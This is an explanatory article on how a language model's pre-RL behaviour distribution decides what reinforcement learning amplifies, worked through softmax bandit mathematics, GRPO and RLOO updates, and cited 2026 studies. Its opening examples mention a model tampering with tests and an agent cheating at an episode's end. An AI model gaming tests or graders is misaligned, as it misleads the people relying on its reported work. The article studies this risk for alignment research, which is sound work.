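# How the starting policy shapes what reinforcement learning reinforces

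## The starting policy and how it is modelled

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it try things and scoring the results. A grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, apply RL late in training, to a model that can already write and already has habits. When asked to fix a bug, for example, the model may usually fix it, sometimes give up, and occasionally tamper with the test instead. The algorithm can score only the answers the model produces, so the initial proportions of these behaviours affect which become more common, which level off and which disappear.

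The effect matters most when the reward doesn't distinguish between methods. If an honest method and a dishonest one earn the same score, RL may favour whichever was more likely at the start. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers and users intend, have therefore begun to ask what a model should be like before RL begins. They have had little evidence to work with. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that most work on RL ignores the pretraining that came before it, and that pretraining data are so vast and uncontrolled that it is hard to tell which stage produced a given behaviour. Much of the argument rests instead on very small mathematical models.

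### From raw text to reinforcement learning

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the resulting model as a distribution of writers, meaning that it can produce text in the manner of many kinds of people. The model is still a poor assistant at this point. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) started RL from copies of a model saved partway through pretraining. When it tested copies that had no further training, it put eight worked examples into the prompt because those copies could not consistently follow question-and-answer instructions.

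*Midtraining* trains the model in the same way, on documents the developer has chosen for a purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the word for the final 10% of base-model training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a version that comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this version, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss a Model Spec, a written account of how it should behave, before it trains on demonstrations of that behaviour.

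The next stage is usually *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example transcripts. When SFT prepares a model for RL, some researchers call it a warm start. Others call it a cold start, as *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* does. Developers can also skip SFT. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with RL directly after pretraining, but its full R1 recipe put SFT first, as the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* describes.

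Before RL, the training text comes from outside the model, so a developer can teach the model something it would never have written unprompted. Researchers call this off-policy learning. RL on tasks with checkable answers is typically on-policy, meaning that the rewards come from samples of the current model, as *ff-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) notes. It neither rewards nor penalises an answer that the model never gives, however good that answer would have been. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a way of answering that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

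### One prompt, three behaviours, four attempts

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible behaviour a probability in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt. The *starting policy* is the model's distribution over behaviours when RL begins.

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that adds up the numbers in a nested list, and automatic tests check the result. The model either writes a working function with a loop (A), writes a working function with recursion, meaning the function calls itself (B), or writes something that fails the tests (C). The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

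The small models nearly all use a *softmax policy*. Each behaviour *i* has a score, its *logit* zᵢ, and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of everyone's exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities alone. Here is one possible starting policy.

| Behaviour | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
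|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, loop | 1.10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 | +0.6 |
| B, recursion | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | +0.6 |
| C, fails | 1.79 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.4 |

The last column holds the *advantage*, a behaviour's reward minus the policy's current average reward. That average is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.4, so both working functions have an advantage of 0.6. Advantages change during training, and once the model passes nine times in ten, a pass has an advantage of only 0.1.

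In practice, the training algorithm has to estimate the average from samples. It draws a *group*, a set of attempts at the same prompt, and compares their rewards. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a typical configuration of 128 questions per update and eight attempts at each. Four attempts are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the four attempts show behaviours A, C, C and C. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, so the attempt that showed A has an estimated advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Behaviour B would also have received a reward of 1, but with a probability of 0.10 per attempt, it is absent from about two in three groups of four.

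A *policy gradient* algorithm then shifts the logits in the direction that should raise the average reward. In this small policy, each logit changes by the sum of the advantages of the attempts that showed its behaviour, divided by the group size and multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the step size. With a learning rate of 1, A's logit rises by about 0.19, C's falls by the same amount, and B's does not change. The probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 to roughly 0.38, 0.10 and 0.52.

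Two algorithms of this type are common in the literature, and they compute the advantages differently. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean reward of the *other* attempts in the group from each attempt's reward. The success gets an advantage of +1, because the other three attempts average 0, and each failure gets −1/3, because the other three average 1/3. These advantages are 4/3 times the earlier ones. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the mean of the whole group and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. If all four attempts had failed, or all four had passed, every advantage would be zero under either algorithm, and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update.

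A 2024 paper on DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO as a way to use less memory than older methods that train a second network to estimate how well an answer will score. GRPO has since become a widely used baseline, according to *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026).

The update depends on which four attempts happen to be drawn. Averaging over every group that the policy might produce removes this element of chance. *VSPO* (2026) derives that, before any division by the spread, the expected push on a behaviour is proportional to its probability times its true advantage. *Full-gradient dynamics* are the path that training would follow if every update equalled the average update and the steps were very small.

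Many recipes also include a *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the starting policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum, over behaviours, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old. For the single update above, the divergence is about 0.015. *Don't Peek at the Answer* weights the penalty by 0.005, which would make the penalty for this step less than a ten-thousandth of a point, against a gain of 0.08 in average reward. A penalty this small barely restrains the first steps, though it grows as the policy moves further away. Rad and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments. On-policy training itself also seems to keep the policy somewhat close to the start. *RL's Razor* found that, among the many solutions to a task, on-policy updates favour those at a small KL distance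 from the original model.

### Whole answers as arms of a bandit

The toy models sort a language model's many possible outputs into three behaviours. Even a short function can be written in an astronomical number of ways, counting differences in variable names, comments and spacing, and a softmax over all of them would be uninformative.

Rad and colleagues fix one prompt and consider all the answers the model could give up to some maximum length. They sort these answers into a few recurring kinds, which they call reasoning modes, such as standard solution paths or familiar templates. A mode's probability is the total probability of its answers, and each mode gets an effective logit that reproduces that total. This makes the prompt a *multi-armed bandit*, the standard problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with different payouts. Each mode is an arm, and each answer is one pull.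 Treating a whole answer as a single decision is reasonable because the grader in this kind of training scores the complete response, not individual words.

This simplification leaves out a lot. A bandit's logits can change independently, whereas a real network uses the same billions of parameters to generate every answer to every prompt. An update that favours recursion on the nested-list problem may therefore favour recursion elsewhere too, or change how often the model fails at something unrelated. Each arm's reward is also fixed, so the bandit can choose the "loop" arm more often but can't represent a model gradually getting better at writing loops.

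The bandit model does not fit long tasks well. A coding agent may work honestly for two hundred steps and then cheat on the last one, but the sorting puts the whole episode in one category, so the analysis does not show when the cheating began. The bandit also has only one prompt, so it cannot test the effect of task diversity. *Physics of RL*, which uses a different toy model, suggests that a more diverse set of RL tasks makes a model more likely to come to reason about what earns reward, even if such reasoning was rare at the start.

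The simplified system is small enough to solve exactly, and two runs differ only in their starting probabilities. This makes it a good place to look for an effect of initialisation, provided one then checks for that effect in a real model.

### Where the models come from

Rad and colleagues published their bandit analysis of GRPO in January 2026. They focused less on initialisation than on whether a grader's mistakes merely slow learning or can reverse it. They derived the competition among equally correct modes from the same equations.

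In mid-2026, Geodesic Research, an AI safety non-profit in Cambridge, UK, published a post on toy models that puts the starting policy at the centre. Edward James Young wrote the first draft. Geodesic looks for mixes of midtraining documents and warm-start transcripts that will leave a model robustly aligned through the RL that follows. The post was meant to illustrate why the *pre-RL alignment checkpoint* might matter, an idea introduced in two earlier posts about the group's research plans. The term refers to the alignment-relevant properties that pretraining, midtraining and the warm start have given a model by the time heavy RL begins.

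Geodesic simulates a softmax policy over three behaviours, much like the example above, and trains it with RLOO. Geodesic notes that RLOO and GRPO are equivalent, up to the learning rate, if GRPO makes only one update per batch of samples and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Geodesic expects GRPO to behave similarly in general, but its post includes no GRPO simulations.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, July 2026) uses closely related mathematics. It also puts a softmax over a few options, but each option is a complete policy with its own rule for how to behave in each kind of situation. Geodesic credits the paper with the first proof of the *rich-get-richer effect*, in which the likelier of two equally rewarded behaviours becomes even more likely relative to the other. Lennie Wells contributed to both works,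 so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Neither group claims that the mathematics alone shows much. Barzdukas and colleagues call theirs a sanity check, and went on to train language models. Geodesic offers its simulations as "intuition pumps" and warns that they "definitely aren't proof" that language models will show the same effects. Geodesic also acknowledges that the exact paths depend on the softmax form of the policy, and lists experiments that could test whether the effects occur in real models.

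### Reading the triangle

A policy over three behaviours can be drawn in two dimensions, because its three probabilities sum to 1 and so only two are independent. Geodesic draws it as a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents a policy that always produces one particular behaviour. If the triangle's height is 1, the probability of a behaviour is the perpendicular distance from the point to the side opposite that behaviour's corner. The three distances add up to 1 wherever the point lies. At the centre each probability is one third, and on a side the probability of the behaviour at the opposite corner is zero.

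Policies can be plotted as points in a triangle with C, the failing behaviour, at the top, A at the bottom left and B at the bottom right. A point's height above the base is the chance of failure. The starting policy in the table sits at a height of 0.60, left of the vertical midline because A is likelier than B. The straight line from the top corner through that point contains all the policies in which A is three times as likely as B. If training made success more common without changing this ratio, the point would move down the line to the base. The update worked out by hand lowers the point to 0.52 and moves it left of the line, towards A.

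In the full-gradient diagrams, arrows show the direction and size of the average update at each point in the triangle, and curves trace whole training runs. For runs with random sampling, Geodesic also plots the left-to-right spread of the end points. The post uses only three behaviours so that readers can see the paths, and it leaves open whether anything qualitatively different happens with more.

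## Why the likelier of two equally rewarded behaviours pulls ahead

The update worked out by hand favoured the loop (A) over recursion (B) partly by luck, because recursion never came up in the four attempts. But averaged over every group of attempts the policy might produce, the update still raises A's logit three times as much as B's, although both behaviours earn a reward of 1. A little algebra shows that this follows from how a softmax policy learns.

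### The gradient of the average reward

Write rᵢ for the reward of behaviour *i* and V for the policy's average reward, V = Σₖ pₖrₖ. A policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to the effect that a small change in it would have on V. Raising zᵢ increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). That probability has to come from the other behaviours, and behaviour *k* gives it up at the rate pᵢpₖ. Weighting each change by its reward and adding them up gives

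∂V/∂zᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ pₖrₖ = pᵢ(rᵢ − V)

Under full-gradient dynamics, logit *i* moves at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − V), which is the behaviour's probability times its advantage. The probability appears because the algorithm can credit a behaviour only in the attempts that show it. In the earlier example, the logits of A, B and C move at rates of 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24.

Now compare two behaviours. Since pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ), the logarithm of the ratio is just zᵢ − zⱼ, and it changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − V) − pⱼ(rⱼ − V). If both behaviours earn the same reward r, this simplifies to

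d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (r − V)(pᵢ − pⱼ)

When both behaviours earn more than the average, r − V is positive and the update shifts the ratio of their probabilities towards the likelier one. The next update then favours that behaviour even more, a rich-get-richer effect.

When two behaviours get less reward than the average, r − V is negative and the gap between them narrows. Suppose a model fails in one way 60% of the time and in another way 20% of the time. The update pushes harder against the more common failure, so the two become more nearly equal as success replaces both. Two behaviours with the same middling reward can move apart while the model is doing badly and the average is below their reward, then move back together once a more highly rewarded behaviour has raised the average above it.

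The policy stops changing when all the behaviours in use earn the same reward, because V then equals that reward and every advantage is zero. In the triangle, this is true along the whole base, where the model never fails. A policy that always uses the loop earns the same reward there as one that chooses loop or recursion with equal probability. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the objective as independent of how probability is divided among correct answers. The preference for A therefore comes from the path that softmax gradient ascent takes to the base, not from the reward.

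When two behaviours both earn the highest available reward and one starts out likelier, the ratio of its probability to the other's strictly increases throughout training. Geodesic gives a short proof. A softmax never reduces a probability to exactly zero, so V stays below the maximum reward as long as some behaviour in the policy earns less. Both factors in the equation are therefore positive whenever *i* is likelier than *j*, and the log-ratio rises. For *i* to lose its lead, the log-ratio would have to fall to zero, which is impossible because it starts above zero and rises for as long as *i* is ahead.

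### From 12% and 8% to 88% and 10%

The proof gives a direction but no size. Barzdukas and colleagues proved the same result with a change of variable that also yields the size. Instead of the logit, they track its reciprocal exponential, exp(−zᵢ). Its rate of change is −exp(−zᵢ) pᵢ(rᵢ − V), and because pᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the softmax total Z, the exponentials cancel:

d/dt exp(−zᵢ) = −(rᵢ − V)/Z

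The right-hand side depends on the behaviour only through its reward. For two equally rewarded behaviours, the reciprocals exp(−zᵢ) and exp(−zⱼ) therefore change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant throughout training. The sum of all the logits is also constant, because their rates of change add up to Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ − V, which is zero.

These two facts are enough to follow a whole training run. Suppose the policy starts with A at 12%, B at 8% and failure at 80%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so we can choose logits whose exponentials are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.80.

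- The reciprocals of A and B are 1/0.12 = 8.33 and 1/0.08 = 12.5. Their difference stays at 4.17.
- A constant sum of logits means a constant product of exponentials, 0.12 × 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.00768.
- When failure has fallen to 1%, its exponential must be 1/99 of the other two combined.

The only positive numbers that meet all three conditions are about 1.79 for A, 0.212 for B and 0.020 for failure. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 88.5%, 10.5% and 1%. A was one and a half times as likely as B at the start and is now about eight and a half times as likely.

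The same method works for any other failure rate. In the table, training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so at a learning rate of 0.1, one unit is ten updates.

| Failure | A | B | Ratio of A to B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 8% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 32.6% | 17.4% | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 57.9% | 22.1% | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 69.3% | 20.7% | 3.3 | 12.6 |
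| 5% | 77.2% | 17.8% | 4.3 | 19.5 |
| 1% | 88.5% | 10.5% | 8.5 | 67 |
| 0.1% | 96.0% | 3.9% | 25 | 545 |

B's probability nearly triples before it starts to decline. Early on, both working methods take probability from failure. Later, little failure is left and A gains mostly from B. B's logit still rises throughout training, but its exponential climbs from 0.08 towards a ceiling of 0.24 (the reciprocal of 4.17), while A's grows without limit. Someone watching only the first part of the run would see recursion becoming more common and might conclude that training was encouraging it.

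The table also shows that the last stage is slow. With these rewards, the log-ratio grows at a rate equal to the failure rate times A's lead over B. That product starts at 0.032, peaks at about 0.08 when the failure rate is somewhat over a third, and is below 0.008 by the time the failure rate reaches 1%. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes seven times as long as all the training before it and only triples the ratio.

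Mei and Osband (2026) note in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that a softmax policy gradient approaches its best reward at a rate of order 1/t. In this example, the failure rate eventually falls as 1/(2t) and the ratio of A to B grows in proportion to the square root of t, so doubling the ratio takes four times as much training. A would not be a hundred times as likely as B until about time 9,000. A does eventually dominate in the mathematics, but a real run may stop long before then, with both methods still in use.

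How much more likely A becomes than B depends heavily on their starting probabilities. If A and B begin at 10.5% and 9.5%, with failure still at 80%, A is only about twice as likely as B when failure reaches 1%. The policy's initial success rate matters too. If A begins at 54%, B at 36% and failure at just 10%, the ratio starts at 1.5 as before but reaches only 2.4 when failure reaches 1%. The ratio changes only while there is failure left to remove, and a policy that already succeeds most of the time has little. In this model, RL therefore amplifies existing preferences most on tasks the policy is initially bad at.

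Geodesic illustrates the effect with two triangles for a case in which two good behaviours earn the same reward and a third, failure, earns less. The exact rewards don't matter, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the advantages, and scaling them only changes the effective learning rate. One triangle shows the arrows. The other shows five runs that start with the same chance of failure but divide the remaining probability differently between the two good behaviours. Each run that starts with one good behaviour likelier than the other bends towards that behaviour's corner.

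The worked example would trace a similar curve. While failure falls from 80% to 50%, the point drops almost vertically, moving left by less than 6% of the triangle's width. Most of its movement towards A's corner happens close to the base.

### Many ways to succeed and many ways to fail

Real prompts have more than two correct answers and more than one kind of mistake. Rad and colleagues deal with this by splitting the policy into three parts: the total probability of error, each correct mode's share of the successes, and each incorrect mode's share of the errors. Write e for the total error, yᵢ for the share of correct mode *i*, and xᵢ for the share of incorrect mode *i*. With a perfect grader the equations become

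dyᵢ/dt = κ yᵢ(yᵢ − Σₖ yₖ²)

dxᵢ/dt = −κ xᵢ(xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ²)

de/dt = −κ e(1 − e)(Σₖ yₖ² + Σₖ xₖ²)

The factor κ is positive and sets how fast the policy changes. It shrinks towards zero as the error rate approaches 0 or 1. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes only κ here, so the policy passes through the same points at a different speed.

The sum Σₖ yₖ² is the probability that two correct answers, drawn at random, use the same mode. A correct mode gains share if its share is above this threshold and loses share if it is below. In the worked example, the shares start at 0.6 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so A gains and B loses. With three modes at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the threshold is 0.345, so the second-largest mode also gains at first. But the threshold rises as the shares become more uneven, and that mode soon falls below it.

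Rad and colleagues proved that two correct modes can never swap places, and that the mode that starts out largest eventually accounts for all the success unless another is exactly tied with it. Modes exactly tied for the lead share the success equally, though even the smallest difference between them would grow.

The incorrect modes follow the same equation with the sign reversed, so their shares drift towards equality. Rare kinds of failure therefore last longer than common ones and can even become more frequent for a while, although total error falls throughout. If the policy with A at 12% and B at 8% has a common failure at 78% and a rare one at 2%, the update lowers the common failure's probability so sharply that the probability of everything else rises. This includes the rare failure, which at first grows by about 10% per unit of training time despite earning no reward.

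The third equation relates this competition to the speed of learning. Error falls faster when successes are concentrated in one mode and failures in another, because the sum in brackets can then be as high as 2. With ten equally common ways to succeed and ten equally common ways to fail, the sum is only 0.2. A model with varied behaviour therefore improves more slowly at first than an equally accurate model with less varied behaviour.

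Reinforcement learning favours the answers the grader rewards, whether or not they are correct. If a faulty grader passes wrong answers more often than right ones, wrong answers earn above-average reward. They then concentrate on whichever mistake was most common at the start, while the probabilities of the different correct answers become more equal.

Some of this shows up in language models. In *G2RPO*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. They sampled 16 attempts per prompt and grouped similar ones automatically by their text. The average number of distinct correct approaches per prompt fell from 2.35 to 1.97 in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 3.36 to 1.45 in a 14-billion-parameter base model. In the base model, the chance that two correct answers shared an approach rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Accuracy on the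 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 38.7% to 46.7% in the smaller model and from 9.2% to 37.5% in the larger.

The larger model's results fit the prediction well, and that model also had more left to learn. But these averages don't show which approach won, so they would look much the same if chance, rather than the starting probabilities, had determined the winner.

### Who showed it first

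The July 2026 proof by Barzdukas and colleagues covers one half of a proposition. The other half is that every mixture component that earns less than the maximum eventually loses all its weight. They acknowledge that this half follows from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), but describe the growing ratio between optimal components as, "to our knowledge, novel".

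The effect already appears, for tasks graded right or wrong, in Rad and colleagues' January 2026 paper, which Barzdukas and colleagues do not cite. If we divide the first of the three equations by yᵢ and subtract the same expression for mode *j*, we find that log(yᵢ/yⱼ) grows at the rate κ(yᵢ − yⱼ), which is the rich-get-richer effect. The January paper also proves which mode wins in the end. The July proof is more general in one respect, because it allows any number of different reward levels.

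A second paper from January 2026, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also derives the log-ratio equation and explains the feedback loop in much the same words Geodesic later used. But it overstates where the loop leads, claiming that once one outcome has the largest product of probability and advantage, the policy moves irreversibly towards it. This is true when the leading outcomes earn equal rewards, but when rewards are unequal, a common but second-best behaviour can have the largest product at first and still lose, since its weight must eventually go to zero.

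Earlier papers came close to this result. The 2020 paper handles ties by adding up the probabilities of all the best actions, so it doesn't show how the total is divided among them. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) noted that optimisation can commit to one optimal action at the expense of another, but treated this as a difficulty for proofs about convergence rates. In April 2025, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* proved that a policy trained on random samples without a KL penalty ends up using a single correct answer, but its theorem doesn't identify which one. Later that year, *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* traced the loss of diversity to two biases in training. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* summarises these biases as amplifying imbalances already present in the base model.

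Among these works, the two January papers were the first to derive the full-gradient effect for equally rewarded behaviours, and Rad and colleagues were the first to prove that the behaviour that starts out likeliest ends up with all the probability. Barzdukas and colleagues extended the growing-ratio result to arbitrary rewards, and Geodesic gave the simplest proof.

Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether, with arbitrary rewards, the leading optimal component takes all the weight or several can keep some of it. The two conserved quantities from the worked example show that the leader takes all the weight in this case as well. The proof of the proposition's first half shows that the logit of every suboptimal component falls without limit. Since the sum of all the logits is constant, at least one optimal logit must rise without limit, and its reciprocal exponential must shrink to zero.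 The differences between the optimal components' reciprocal exponentials are fixed, so the one that shrinks to zero must be the smallest, which belongs to the initial leader. Every optimal component that started behind keeps a reciprocal exponential above zero, so its weight relative to the leader's vanishes.

By October 2026 the result had become background knowledge. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) states the winner-take-all limit for correct modes and credits other 2026 papers with the analysis behind it. It also lists what the idealised model leaves out: KL and entropy terms, finite step sizes, clipping (a cap on how far one update can move the policy), optimiser details, and parameters shared between modes. Some of these omissions matter a great deal, and a different algorithm can remove the effect altogether. The model also assumes full-gradient dynamics,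 under which two behaviours that start equally likely stay that way forever, whereas in a real run the first few random samples would separate them.

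## How chance in the first batches picks a winner

If each update used the exact gradient, two behaviours that started out equally likely and earned equal reward would stay equally likely. But real training estimates each update from a handful of attempts, which seldom include equal numbers of both. Two runs that start from the same balanced policy, with the same rewards and settings, can therefore end up favouring different behaviours.

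### One update from a balanced start

In the earlier nested-list example, the loop (A) and recursion (B) might each start with a probability of 20%, and failure (C) with 60%. The algorithm draws eight attempts. Groups of eight average 1.6 loops and 1.6 recursions, but the counts in any one group are whole numbers, and in about 78% of groups one of the two methods appears more often than the other. This group might have two loops, one recursion and five failures.

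RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts from each attempt's reward. Two of the other seven passed for each success, so its advantage is 1 − 2/7 = 5/7. Three passed for each failure, so its advantage is 0 − 3/7 = −3/7. With a learning rate of 1, the update is as follows.

| Behaviour | Attempts | Advantage of each | Logit change | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
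| A, loop | 2 | +0.71 | +0.18 | 20% | 26% |
| B, recursion | 1 | +0.71 | +0.09 | 20% | 24% |
| C, fails | 5 | −0.43 | −0.27 | 60% | 50% |

The logits of both working methods rise, but A's rises twice as much because A was sampled twice. A is now about 1.09 times as likely as B, although the grader gave them the same score.

The lead is fragile at first. By the log-ratio equation, the average next update would add only about 0.011 to the log-ratio of A to B, while chance in the next draw typically shifts it by about 0.13 either way. A single group with an extra recursion could therefore wipe out the lead. But chance shifts favour A and B almost equally often, while the average update always favours whichever is ahead, so its effect accumulates over many updates. If every later update matched the average, A would be at about 59.5% and B at 39.5% by the time failure reached 1%, with the whole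 gap due to one extra loop in the first group of eight.

### How widely the runs spread

Geodesic simulated this situation with RLOO, starting every run from the same policy, in which the two best-rewarded behaviours were equally likely. The final policies were widely scattered between the two corners when the runs used small groups, a high learning rate and fewer updates. They varied less with large groups, a low learning rate and many updates, because each update was closer to the full gradient.

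Geodesic changed group size, learning rate and number of updates together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed. But we can work out their effects algebraically. In one update, the random part of the change in the log-ratio is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. A lower learning rate also means more updates for the same amount of progress, and their random parts partly cancel. Over a whole run, the spread therefore depends on the learning rate divided by the group size, so raising the learning rate tenfold requires groups ten times as large to keep the spread the same.

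If a policy starts at 10% A, 10% B and 80% failure, with a learning rate of 0.1, chance typically leads it to favor one success over the other, but not to produce it almost exclusively. In a small-noise approximation, the typical split between A and B when failure reaches 1% is about 60 to 40 with groups of 16 and about 55 to 45 with groups of 64. A and B are equally likely to have the larger share, and roughly a third of runs would be more lopsided than these figures.

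*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) shows that policy gradient learning on a multi-armed bandit follows a Langevin equation, which physicists use to describe a particle that is pushed steadily in one direction while being jostled at random. The learning rate sets the size of both the push and the jostling. Physicists call the steady push "drift", a word geneticists use for the random part.

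### Genetic drift, with and without a pull

In a small population, a gene variant that neither helps nor harms can still spread to every member or die out, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring. The standard Wright–Fisher model of this *genetic drift* draws each generation at random from the one before. If half of a population carries the variant, the share in the next generation typically differs from half by 12.5 percentage points when the population is 16 and by 6.25 points when it is 64, so quadrupling the population halves the random variation. Drift stops at *fixation*, when everyone or no one carries the variant, because the next generation can then only copy the last.

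*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) derives an equation of the same type for language-model training, with batch size in place of population size. The variance of the noise in a behaviour's probability *p* is proportional to p(1 − p) divided by the batch size, so the noise is zero at a corner of the triangle, where one behaviour has all the probability.

They use this equation to distinguish two kinds of collapse. In the first, the average update favours the correct answer that is already most likely, and noise matters mainly when the top answers are about equally likely. They find this in STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. In the second, which they call neutral drift, the average update doesn't change the ratio between correct answers, and only sampling noise does. They place GRPO in this category.

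To test the idea, they simulated a policy over 12 possible answers. Eight were correct, divided among three strategies, and four were wrong. They counted a run as fixed when one answer held at least 75% of the probability and one strategy at least 90%. STaR collapsed almost immediately. With GRPO at a batch size of 16, the median run took about 4,700 updates to reach fixation. At a batch size of 64, no run had reached it when the simulation ended at 5,000 updates. If fixation time grows in proportion to batch size, as it does in the genetic model, the larger batch would have needed nearly 19,000 updates. The result fits that prediction but can't confirm it, because each setting had only five runs and the simulation ended too early.

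It is also unclear how much of this was neutral drift. Under Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's rule for their theoretical version of GRPO, every correct answer gets the same score, whatever the batch contained. That would keep the ratios between correct answers fixed, so the noise must have entered some other way. They also ran a version with ordinary policy gradient updates to softmax logits, and such updates favour the leader on average.

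Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar call GRPO neutral, while Rad and colleagues derived a pull towards the initial leader, because the two groups assume different update rules. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use replicator dynamics, in which a behaviour's probability grows at a relative rate equal to its advantage, so the ratio between equally rewarded behaviours stays the same. Rad and colleagues use the softmax policy gradient, which has an extra factor of the behaviour's probability, so the behaviour that starts out more likely grows faster.

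In Rad and colleagues' averaged equations, even a softmax policy gradient doesn't move the policy when the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often. In a real run, individual groups of answers would still contain both passes and fails, so the policy would wander at random.

### A collapse cycle and a test of it

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* combines the chance imbalance and the pull in a cycle of four steps:

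1. The likelier of two correct answers tends to appear in more of the sampled attempts.
2. Every correct attempt receives the same advantage, so the answer that appears more often gets a larger total push.
3. The gap between the two answers grows, which makes the next group more uneven.
4. An answer whose probability falls far below one divided by the group size hardly ever appears, so it gets almost no reinforcement and is unlikely to recover.

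If the answers start equally likely, chance creates the first imbalance. The paper compares the process to a Pólya urn, a box of coloured balls to which someone keeps adding more of whichever colours they have just drawn. Early draws matter most because each new ball changes the mixture less as the urn fills. But the mixture in a standard urn doesn't drift towards one colour on average, because the expected share of each colour never changes. An urn that starts with one red and one blue ball and gains one ball per draw is equally likely to settle at any proportion of red.

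The paper's proof that the gap widens at an accelerating rate also assumes that the advantage of a correct attempt is constant. But the advantage shrinks as the model improves. Under GRPO, it falls from about 1 when half the attempts succeed to about 0.1 when 99% do. Any acceleration therefore happens only early in training.

The controlled test used GRPO to train a softmax policy over 20 outputs, three of them correct, for 300 updates. It covered three starting policies, with five random seeds for each.

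| Starting shares among correct outputs | Which output won in the five runs |
|---|---|
| 57%, 29%, 14% | The initial leader, five times |
| 41%, 32%, 27% | The initial leader, five times |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | One output three times, the other two once each |

All five runs from the uniform start collapsed, though more slowly than runs that started with a strongly favoured output. According to the paper, each winning output won because it was over-represented in the first batch. The results don't establish that, because the paper reports which output won but not what the first batches contained. The worked update also shows that a later group can easily reverse an early lead.

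The unequal starts are more useful for separating pull from drift. Under neutral drift, a variant's chance of taking over equals its starting share. An output with 41% of the correct probability would win all five runs about 1% of the time, and one with 57% would do so about 6% of the time. All ten wins together would be very unlikely under drift alone. The uniform start can't be used to separate the two explanations, because each output has an equal chance of winning under both.

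### When the split settles

Genetic drift continues as long as two variants remain in the population. Under RLOO and GRPO, however, the policy's random drift stops once the model no longer fails, because a group of samples with identical rewards produces no update.

The noise fades well before that point. At a success rate of 90%, about 43% of groups of eight contain no failures. At 99%, the figure is 92%, so most such prompts contribute nothing unless the training objective includes another term, such as a bonus for randomness. The split between A and B is therefore mostly settled while the model still fails often.

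We can calculate how much an early imbalance grows between two nearly equal behaviours, A and B. Let *s* be the total success rate and L the logarithm of the ratio of A to B. When L is small, it grows at the rate s(1 − s)L/2, according to the log-ratio equation. The logarithm of the odds of success, s/(1 − s), rises at the rate 3s(1 − s)/2. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that L grows in proportion to the cube root of the odds of success.

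A small lead gained when the failure rate is 80% therefore grows about sevenfold, in logarithmic terms, by the time failure reaches 1%, while one gained at a failure rate of 10% only slightly more than doubles. Early samples also add more noise to the ratio, because a success has a larger advantage when successes are rare. For the balanced start with 80% failure, about 80% of the variance in the final log-ratio comes from samples drawn before failure has fallen to 50%. That stage lasts only about 6% of the training time needed to reach 1% failure. At a learning rate of 0.1, it is still more than forty updates, so "the first batches" means a few dozen.

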